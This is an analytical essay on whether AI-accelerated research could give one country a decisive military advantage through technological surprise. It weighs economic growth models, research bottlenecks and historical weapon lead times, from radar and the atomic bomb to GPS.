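# AI-accelerated science and technological surprise as a route to military superiority

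## What is the claim that faster science could win military superiority?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of scientific research, and some strategists expect it to compress decades of progress into a few years. If one country achieved this well before others, its armed forces might gain weapons, defenses or sensors that rivals had not foreseen and could not counter in time. That country could then dictate terms, perhaps even to states with nuclear weapons. The idea has already reached policy discussions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of a race to build AGI, cites the recommendation.

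Technological surprise occurs when a rival fields a new military capability, or uses a known one in a new way, and the other side has no counter ready. The capability need not be secret. A general staff may have read about a weapon for years and still have nothing that works against it when it appears. A decisive advantage is a military lead so large that rivals cannot resist the leader's demands by force, even with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets a higher bar, defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

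### The five links

Getting from faster research to a decisive advantage takes five steps:

1. AI speeds up research in the leading country.
2. The research yields a militarily important breakthrough.
3. Rivals do not foresee it.
4. The leader fields it before they can respond. Fielding means putting a tested and produced system into service, with crews, training, maintenance and doctrine.
5. The capability changes who can coerce whom.

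The claim depends on AI speeding up science. Without a speed-up, the leader is in the kind of competition that defense ministries already plan for. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defense planning relies on a match between the pace of weapons programs and the pace of science. An official who approves a submarine that will serve until late in the century, for example, is betting on what science will offer an enemy over that whole period. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to break this match.

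Faster research gives the leading country no new weapon unless it produces a usable breakthrough. Generous and colleagues see the best prospects in problems whose answers are easy to check, such as designing shaped charges, identifying undersea vehicles, and finding algorithms for factoring large numbers, which could break codes. By their estimate, half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea about factoring. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. This compares a promising idea with algorithms that may all fail, so it shows only that testing unlikely ideas has become cheap. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine US military superiority. They took little comfort from that, because a country that had one would try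 to hide it.

A rival that foresees a new weapon benefits even if it could never build a countermeasure (a device, tactic or deployment that cancels the weapon without copying it). While the leader is developing the weapon, the rival's nuclear forces still work, and it can threaten, sabotage or attack the project. Katzke and Futerman make this point about any AI project that other states can recognize early as a route to military dominance. The point is a problem for the usual case for racing, which assumes that governments understand what advanced AI could do for an army, since otherwise they would have no reason to race. Rivals with that understanding can still be surprised, but only if they know that the leader is pursuing something large and don't know what it is.

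A rival caught off guard may still react in time. Generous and colleagues worry that the United States would be too slow. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. But a leader that needs ships, satellites or missiles to exploit its discovery would also need time to build them, and the rival may already have developed a response. Generous and colleagues themselves say that the United States has developed many options that it chose not to deploy and that do not share the weak points of its present deterrent.

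A new weapon can also work and take an adversary by surprise without much changing relations between the great powers. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. Fearon expects that the first armies to exploit AI on the battlefield may likewise take or keep marginal territory. Such gains matter to the people who live there, but they fall far short of the power to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed state.

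The arithmetic of such a chain is unforgiving. Write p₁ for the probability that AI speeds up research enough, p₂ for the probability of a breakthrough given the speed-up, and so on, each figure assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Then

P(decisive advantage by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If every factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.33, and if every factor is 0.5, it is about 0.03. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

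Defenders of the claim have two fair replies. First, the factors rise together, because a very large speed-up would make a breakthrough more likely and leave rivals less time to notice it. Second, a fast research program would produce many candidate weapons, and only one has to succeed. Ten independent candidates with a one-in-twenty chance each give about a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But their independence is doubtful, because most candidates would depend on the same test ranges and shipyards and face the same enemy arsenals, so whatever stops one will probably stop several.

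### From a result to a weapon in service

Lead time is the time from a discovery, or from the decision to build, to a weapon in use by forces able to operate it. First, scientists establish that an effect exists and is strong enough to exploit, for instance that a passing submarine leaves a trace an instrument can detect. Designers then have to turn the effect into a device that survives seawater or a rocket launch and works with the ship, satellite or network that will carry it. Testers try the parts and then the whole under increasingly realistic war conditions, and send the design back when it fails. Production requires factories, suppliers, materials and inspection. Fielding requires trained crews, spare parts and a doctrine for when to use the new system. Fearon argues that even if an AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, those ideas would still have to pass through factories, production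 processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and the armed forces would face thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in combat.

These requirements vary by military capability. A mathematical discovery that breaks a cipher needs computers and analysts but no assembly line, while a continental missile defense needs nearly everything on the list. An estimate of how much AI speeds up science is therefore little help in predicting lead time unless we know which capability is being developed.

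### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagined a billion scientists in the form of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. He wrote that within years, armed forces without it would be "hopelessly outclassed", and that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". He conceded that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow progress, but he thought that "no godlike advances are necessary". The concession is larger than it looks, because most of the process of turning a laboratory result into a weapon in service consists of what he calls frictions.

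Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more guarded the same year. Katzke and Futerman quote him calling for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, uses the term "superweapons". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions, cites it for the view that powerful AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage, including through novel weapons of mass destruction. The survey quotes passages in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs, and that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI "could reshape world affairs on its own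 terms". The Aztec comparison conveys the size of the gap they have in mind, but it leaves out the hardest step, since a nuclear-armed state, unlike the Aztecs, has the means to destroy its attacker's cities in reply.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US research organization, speak of "wonder weapons". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put them first on the list he gave a subcommittee of the US Senate. He said AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example was a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. He did not say how anyone would build it. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways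 to a wonder weapon", which suggests that no clear pathway was known. He also urged it to have plans ready in case of a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces RAND's research program on the subject, is similarly cautious, accepting AGI as a technically credible possibility but calling its timing and implications uncertain.

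Published versions of the claim differ greatly in confidence. Aschenbrenner predicts an outcome, while Mitre describes a contingency that a prudent government should prepare for. A reader can accept Mitre's position and still think the outcome unlikely.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if two conditions hold. First, the leap in military capability has to be extremely rapid or discontinuous. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects, unless for some reason they let the leader advance unchallenged. Second, the new capability has to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman treat both conditions as assumptions that an advocate of racing must already hold,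 without arguing that either is true. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should find the race extremely dangerous.

The condition about deterrents depends on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an attack and to fire back. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the usual examples, because an attacker has trouble finding them. A counterforce strike is meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might make such a strike more tempting. Better intelligence analysis could reveal the locations of warheads, intercontinental missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could knock out command posts, or the nuclear weapons themselves, before orders to retaliate went out.

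Fearon thinks a state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a disarming first strike or a perfect or nearly perfect defense, and that AI is unlikely to deliver either. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, against an opponent free to add decoys and hide its forces better. He accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against forces that stay as they are, though this would fall well short of a decisive advantage. It would still be dangerous, because it would push the weaker side to build more weapons or adopt riskier postures, and in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to attack.

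His reasoning rests on his view of how nuclear states bargain. He argues that a war between great powers before 1945 resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so a new weapon that wins battles but leaves the loser's warheads intact does not determine which side has to give way.

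Much of the disagreement is about how freely one may speculate about what AI could do. Fearon complains of "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics permits, every defense can be defeated and no policy makes sense. His complaint does not refute Aschenbrenner, who could reply that people in 1900 would have ruled out much that now exists. But it does mean that the claim can be tested only when its advocates name a capability, such as an effective missile shield or a sensor that finds submarines.

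### Two neighboring claims

People often confuse this argument with the idea that AI is itself a weapon. An AI system that pilots drones, picks targets or breaks into computer networks gives its owner an advantage without any new discovery in physics or engineering. Mitre's cyber example is largely of this kind. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so its owner could use such a capability very soon after acquiring it. The effect may also be short-lived. Fearon points out that disabling a nuclear state's command and communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Evidence that AI systems hack well is therefore relevant to the danger of AI as a weapon, but it does not establish that AI-driven research will produce a missile shield.

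The other related claim is that a richer country wins by outproducing its rivals. Mitre treats this as a separate problem, a "systemic shift" in national power, and notes that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more in military innovation than reaching the breakthrough first. Aschenbrenner combines faster science with greater production, describing robot factories that make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones alongside his billion scientists. Fearon doubts that wealth would be enough either. He cites North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and a population 7 percent the size of the United States' and 2 percent the size of China's, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces.

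Faster research could also confer an advantage by making familiar weapons cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* considers a country that uses AI to automate most of the design, systems integration and production labor in its military programs. If an interceptor then cost $100,000 while an enemy missile still cost $1 million, the cost-exchange ratio (what one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending) would favor the defender ten to one, provided that one interceptor stopped one missile. If it took ten interceptors, the advantage would disappear. The article's forecast depends on whether AI can automate most of the intellectual labor and whether doing so cuts costs enough to matter. The leader would still have to build interceptors in large numbers, while its rival would have the chance to add missiles or redesign them.

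## How much could AI speed up research that matters to weapons?

The argument starts with a research speed-up, meaning how many times faster a field advances with AI than it did before. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Each year would then bring as much progress as ten years did before. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the field would reach a level that it would have reached at the old pace only fifty years after that boat retired. Pruet and colleagues chose the factor of ten to make a point about planning, not as a forecast, and they write that there are "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science.

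### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do offer a forecast. They think that AI able to stand in for human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their reasoning rests on an idea production function, an equation from growth economics that relates research effort to progress:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

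- A is the level of technology, which they measure by total factor productivity (the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain). Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate.
- S is research effort, in human researchers or their AI equivalents.
- α is a constant for the overall productivity of research.
- λ captures "stepping on toes": people who do research at the same time duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times more effort in one year yields only about thirty times more progress.
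- β captures "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first. At β = 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same effort yields less than a fifth of the former growth rate.

Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate. The 0.75 is an assumption, and the 2.4 follows from that assumption and the historical data.

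MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold. When the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its historical pace, the equation gives steady technological growth of λ × 4 ÷ β = 1.25 percent a year. A century in a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5 percent. To reach it at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times faster, so effort has to grow by 40 percent a year to maintain the rate. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 1.4^10, about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. (The bracket in their printed formula works out at 1.125 instead of 1.4, but 1.4 is correct and their result uses it.) If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year,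 an increase of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

They expect AI to supply far more than this. Their conservative scenario begins at parity, when AI systems together can do about as much research thinking as all human researchers. A shortage of electric power then stops training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing capacity for running AI doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold in ten years. According to the equation, technology would then reach about 50 times its starting level, an advance that would take more than three hundred years at the old pace.

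The decade in question starts at parity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that the extra effort might take a few more years to produce progress. In March 2025, they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. The online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that top scores on doctoral-level science questions don't show that a model is close to replacing a researcher with a doctorate, and acknowledges that larger training runs might bring smaller and smaller gains.

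### When experiments set the pace

So far the equation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that take time to run, and they adjust for this by splitting effort into thinking (C) and physical work and equipment (P):

Ȧ/A = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

The 0.7 is labor's approximate share of US spending on research and development. If P doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and afterwards thinking has to grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40. Multiplied out, this comes to about 7,400-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which their conservative projection still exceeds a thousand times over. (A later passage in their paper puts the conservative projection at ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their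 own table.)

In one of their notes, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a harsher version, which assumes that AI researchers first do the work that many can do in parallel, until almost nothing remains but to wait for experiments that must run one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. A 10-million-fold increase in effort yields growth of 19.6 percent a year, about thirteen times a baseline of 1.5 percent. Even the hundred-trillion-fold increase in their aggressive scenario would not quite double that rate. This version also ignores fishing out, and they concede that including it would mean the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends much more on the form of the equation than on the number of AI researchers.

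The version with C and P allows thought to replace equipment without limit, so a country with one wind tunnel could reach any rate of progress if it had enough thinkers. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, rejects this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The paper models research as a set of tasks that contribute to a result, with a parameter θ that sets how much a slow task holds back the rest. At θ = 0, the tasks combine as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, and a large enough gain in one task can make up for any shortfall in another. At θ = −1, they combine as a harmonic mean, in which the smallest values dominate, so progress has a ceiling however clever the AI becomes.

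His results for θ = −1 reduce to a simple rule. Let q be the share of present research spending that goes to tasks AI can't improve. The largest possible speed-up for a given budget is then 1/q². The square arises because AI helps twice: it removes the delay from its own tasks, and it frees money for the slow ones. Jones works through four cases in which about a third of spending now goes to machines, buildings and materials and two thirds to people:

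| What AI achieves | Share it can't improve (q) | Ceiling on speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity in half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Unlimited productivity in all of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus a quarter of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 90 percent of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The impressive result in the last row assumes that every telescope, furnace and particle accelerator also becomes infinitely productive. If half of the non-human tasks stay as they are, the same rule gives a ceiling of about 18. If AI took over every human task as well, the ceiling would still be only 36. Where an experiment has to run its course and more money can't speed it up, the second benefit disappears and the ceiling drops toward 1/q. Even under the more generous rule, a tenfold speed-up requires q to be below about a third.

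The evidence for θ = −1 comes partly from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But they inferred it from differences among the people on research teams, so it may not describe teams of people and machines. As further evidence, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The blog series *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* makes the bottleneck argument differently, by multiplying the productivities of four stages of research. But multiplying them puts no ceiling on overall productivity, so a thousandfold gain at one stage would make the whole process a thousand times more productive, however weak the other stages were.

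MacAskill and Moorhouse have several answers to the bottleneck objection. One is that total progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if high-energy physics didn't advance. This defends their forecast but does little to support the military argument, because a country that needs a more powerful laser can't use progress in computational biology instead.

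Their better answer is that abundant thought would make experiments more productive. It would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most useful experiment and extract everything from its data. AI could also reexamine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually direct robots to run the rest. Some delays in research come from a lack of contact among researchers rather than from equipment. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans, which found that when the people who held the ideas behind an important materials innovation were several acquaintances apart, the discovery came more than 50 percent more slowly on average, and in some cases more than a decade later. An AI that knows both fields doesn't depend on such contacts to connect the ideas.

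A government could also exceed Jones's ceilings by spending more on laboratories. In his model, doubling the budget at first doubles progress if prices stay the same. But building laboratories takes time and is visible from outside.

### Better predictions from wrong theories

Bottlenecks limit the benefit of AI, but the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), raise the possibility that AI slows scientific progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The yearly output of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the preceding twenty years fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015. They admit that all such measures have flaws. One popular index of "disruptive"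 papers classes AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as not disruptive.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same work by Bloom and colleagues that supplies MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers, but they doubt that ideas are simply running out, since new tools keep opening new fields. They find it more plausible that science slows down because it produces too many papers. Researchers can read only so many, so as the number grows they pay more attention to work that is already famous, and they are rewarded for publishing safe work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation assumes that more effort always brings more progress, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI that produces more papers could slow progress down.

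Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about theories is more relevant to weapons. They fear that AI will keep wrong theories in use in every field by correcting their predictions. Ancient and medieval astronomers put the Earth at the center of the universe and still predicted the planets' movements very well, because they corrected each error by adding another small circle to a planet's path. Better predictions would never have led them to the Sun-centered model, which replaced theirs because it was simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits extremely well without finding the law of gravity behind them.

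Many weapons problems don't require a correct theory. An engineer who has to predict how a known alloy behaves at a known temperature can use a model that nobody understands, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that understanding may matter less in applied work such as weather forecasting or materials synthesis. Relying on such a model is riskier for a weapon based on a new effect, because the model would have to predict conditions for which it has no data. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research by Hao and colleagues in six fields, which found that papers using AI more often solved known problems within existing frameworks than posed new ones. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* lists in its references a 2026 *Nature* article by Hao and colleagues titled "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". If military research follows the same pattern,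 AI will mostly improve weapons that rivals already know about.

Using AI can also introduce errors into research. Narayanan and Kapoor report that older machine-learning methods led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found no clinically useful tool. Weapons programs have some protection because mistakes can be exposed when a device fails on the test range. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies also discover faulty software through testing or customer use, while errors in published science can last for years.

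A reader of the essay fairly objected that it concerns AI resembling the language models of July 2025, whereas people who predict a century of progress in a decade have very different future systems in mind. An AI that could invent and test theories as well as the best physicists would not keep using a bad one for long. The attention problem would also be smaller in a closed program whose AI researchers can read everything and don't need to publish for their careers. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a slowdown is inevitable, and they suggest using AI to find errors in scientific papers and code. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust paper counts as a measure of research speed, but it is weak evidence that AI will slow a well-run weapons laboratory.

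### Which military fields could move fastest

Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly where experiments make up much of the work. His reasoning gives a rough ranking of weapons-related fields by how much AI could speed them up, from those that depend most on thought and simulation to those that depend least on them.

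| Field | What thought and simulation can settle | What still takes physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Nearly everything, since a computer can check a proof or run a program | Little beyond the computers themselves |
| Signal processing | New ways to pick a faint signal out of noise | Recordings from real sensors in real conditions |
| Materials | Which compounds should be stable, and some of their properties | Making samples and testing them for strength, heat and wear |
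| Aerodynamics | Airflow around shapes at well-studied speeds | Wind-tunnel and flight tests, above all at more than five times the speed of sound |
| Nuclear and directed-energy physics (lasers and microwave beams) | Variations on designs for which test data exist | Experiments on a few scarce and costly machines |

*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and discovery, cites a January 2026 report in *New Scientist* that amateurs using AI tools had "stunned" professional mathematicians with their progress on long-standing problems. The essay also describes a theoretical physics result announced in February by researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off one another, a subject physicists had studied for forty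 years. Such claims are easier to verify than most because other experts can check a proof or a formula line by line. But we can't work out the speed-up from these successes without knowing how many other problems the AI failed to solve and how long people would have needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about lost understanding matters less here, since a codebreaker needs only a method that works.

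In signal processing, Pruet and colleagues describe a long-standing effort to use AI to separate the magnetic trace of a submarine from background noise and to combine different kinds of signals. Researchers can try a new algorithm on old recordings within hours. But if the sensor never captured the signal, they need a better sensor, which requires work in materials and engineering.

Generous and colleagues report that AI found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the traditional rate of about 2,500 stable structures a year. But calculations only predict that these compounds are stable, and someone still has to make a compound and test whether it stops a shell or absorbs radar. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was beginning to show promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors, which could make submarine detectors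 more practical, but that no breakthrough had been confirmed. They also quote the chief executive of Microsoft on the company's goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which would be a tenfold speed-up.

Ranking materials above aerodynamics is debatable. Calculations of airflow are more mature than predictions of how a new material will wear, but robots can make and test many small material samples at once, while testing a hypersonic vehicle requires a special wind tunnel or a rocket. Generous and colleagues use weather forecasting as a stand-in for the complex simulations behind modern conventional and nuclear weapons. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. Faster hardware alone, doubling in speed every eighteen months, would not have delivered that gain until 2045.

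The figure comes from the model's developers and measures how quickly a forecast runs. If simulation takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous saves only that half. Weather models also learn from decades of observations, but no comparable data exists for a vehicle with a new shape moving at an untried speed.

Countries that tested many nuclear weapons have archives of test data. US weapons scientists worked for three decades after 1992 without explosive tests by combining simulation with old test data, which shows how much simulation can help with a known design. Simulation helps much less with a design unlike anything in the records. Directed-energy research has a similar limit, because a simulation can't show that a real mirror will survive the beam's heat.

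The best-checked leap so far came outside weapons research, in predicting protein shapes. In the CASP competition, organizers compare predictions with experimental results that the contestants haven't seen. Generous and colleagues note that accuracy on the most difficult proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that pace, predictions would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy AlphaFold achieved a few years later.

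Estimates of the work saved by AlphaFold are enormous but inconsistent. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, called it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes him before disputing such predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the equivalent experimental work at 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years. Neither figure measures how much faster biology now advances. Jones observes that AlphaFold, despite its success, has not by itself done much to speed up the wider work of designing drugs.

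AlphaFold therefore supports both sides. Overall progress in a field may barely change while work on one problem within it suddenly advances by half a century. That jump could be enough for a surprise if a country needs only one more calculation to build a new weapon, but it won't be enough if the weapon also requires a new material, a test facility and a better power source.

### AI systems as researchers

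AlphaFold solves one kind of problem that people chose for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires AI that can do almost all of the thinking in research, including choosing what to try next. Generous and colleagues describe two early attempts at this from 2025. Google's AI Co-Scientist divides the work among several AI agents, which summarize papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments, then revise their proposals using human feedback. The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, wrote a machine-learning paper on its own, and a scientific workshop accepted it. This is an outside check, though workshops usually set a lower bar than major conferences or journals.

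PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) measures something closer to Jones's share of tasks. It tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 real machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Jones reports that the best system managed 21 percent. If those tasks accounted for 21 percent of the cost of research, q would be 0.79 and the ceiling on the speed-up only 1.6. A system that could do 70 percent would raise the ceiling to 11. The 21 percent describes models from early 2025, so it is more useful as an example of how to measure progress than as a limit on later systems. Replicating research that people have already planned and completed is also easier than finding a promising question, and machine learning is a favorable case because most of its experiments run on computers.

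In November 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most consequential defense needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, and contrasted this with the close ties between China's AI companies and its armed forces. A country may therefore lead in AI and still see little speed-up in its secret research. Generous and colleagues also argued that existing theory can't predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover about a military problem, and that the national laboratories will have to run the experiment to find out.

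## How long has it taken to turn a discovery into a fielded weapon?

The table traces eleven past weapons from the founding discovery or idea to first use by armed forces, which gives a rough idea of how long the process takes. The discovery dates are partly a matter of choice, since most weapons rest on several findings. Radar goes back to Heinrich Hertz, who showed in 1888 that solid objects reflect radio waves, but nobody could have built an air-defense network then. The last column therefore counts from the decision to build, when a government committed itself to a usable weapon and not just to research.

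| Weapon | Discovery or founding idea | Decision to build | First successful test | First service use | Years from decision to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (US) | December 1938 | January 1942 | July 1945 | August 1945 | 3.6 |
| Air-defense radar (Britain's Chain Home) | 1888 | December 1935 | February 1935 | May 1937 | 1.4 |
| Proximity fuze (US) | 1939–40 | August 1940 | January 1942 | January 1943 | 2.4 |
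| Jet fighter (Britain's Meteor) | 1930 | February 1941 | March 1943 | July 1944 | 3.4 |
| Atlas intercontinental missile (US) | October 1942 (first successful V-2 flight) | May 1954 | December 1957 | Autumn 1959 | 5.4 |
| Polaris submarine missile (US) | Summer 1956 | December 1956 | April 1959 | November 1960 | 3.9 |
| Stealth aircraft (US F-117) | 1962 | November 1978 | December 1977 (demonstrator) | October 1983 | 4.9 |
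| Satellite navigation (US Transit) | 1957–58 | 1958 | April 1960 | 1964 | About 6 |
| Satellite navigation (US GPS) | 1957–58 | December 1973 | 1978 | December 1993 | 20 |
| Laser weapon (US Navy) | May 1960 (first laser) | No single decision | 1973 (drone shot down) | 2014 | Unclear |
| Hypersonic glider (China's DF-17) | 1944 | Not public | January 2014 (first known flight) | About 2020 | Unknown |

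Where both dates are known, the median time between the decision to develop a system and its entry into service is about four years, and only GPS took much more than six. The time between discovery and decision varies far more, from a few months for the proximity fuze (a small radio set that explodes a shell when it passes close to its target) to 47 years for radar.

Much of the wait between a discovery and a fielded weapon was for other inventions. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how an object's edges scatter radar waves. Lockheed engineers did not turn it into an aircraft design program until 1975, and the F-117 has flat panels because the computers of the time could not calculate the scattering from curved surfaces.

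The satellite navigation systems Transit and GPS grew out of the same observation. Physicists listening to Sputnik in 1957 found that they could work out its orbit from the changing pitch of its signal, and soon realized that a ship could use a satellite with a known orbit to find its own position. Within about six years, Transit was giving submarines an occasional fix. GPS, which gives a continuous position in three dimensions, needed atomic clocks in orbit and two dozen satellites, and took thirty years longer, although American troops used the unfinished system in the 1991 Gulf War. So the same discovery can have a lead time of six years or thirty-six, depending on how ambitious a weapon the armed forces ask for.

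### The atomic bomb

The German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, according to the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that fission might lead to powerful bombs. The American effort stayed small for the next two years. British calculations then showed that a bomb would need kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 rather than tons, and in January 1942 Roosevelt approved an attempt to build a bomb.

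Nobody knew which method of making fissile material would work, so the Manhattan Project, as the Army's program came to be called, paid for several at once. It funded reactors to make plutonium and two ways of separating uranium-235, later adding a third. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, builders put up an enormous gaseous diffusion plant before engineers had a satisfactory version of the porous barrier the process depended on. Copper was short, so the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets in the electromagnetic plant. The project cost about $2 billion at the prices of the time and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

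According to the National Park Service, the first production reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) on September 26, 1944, and full plutonium production power in February 1945. Within hours of the first run at power, the chain reaction died away because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The project recovered quickly because DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling these extra channels overcame the effect of the xenon.

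Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, also had an alternative when its main plutonium design failed. That design fired one piece of plutonium into another, as a gun fires a shell. In 1944, tests on plutonium from a reactor showed that such a bomb would go off too early and fizzle. But a small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives, and within weeks the laboratory reorganized around it. Scientists tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used the gun design, which nobody had tested in a nuclear explosion.

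Preparations to field the bomb also overlapped with the research. Aircrews were training in modified B-29 bombers months before there was a bomb to carry.

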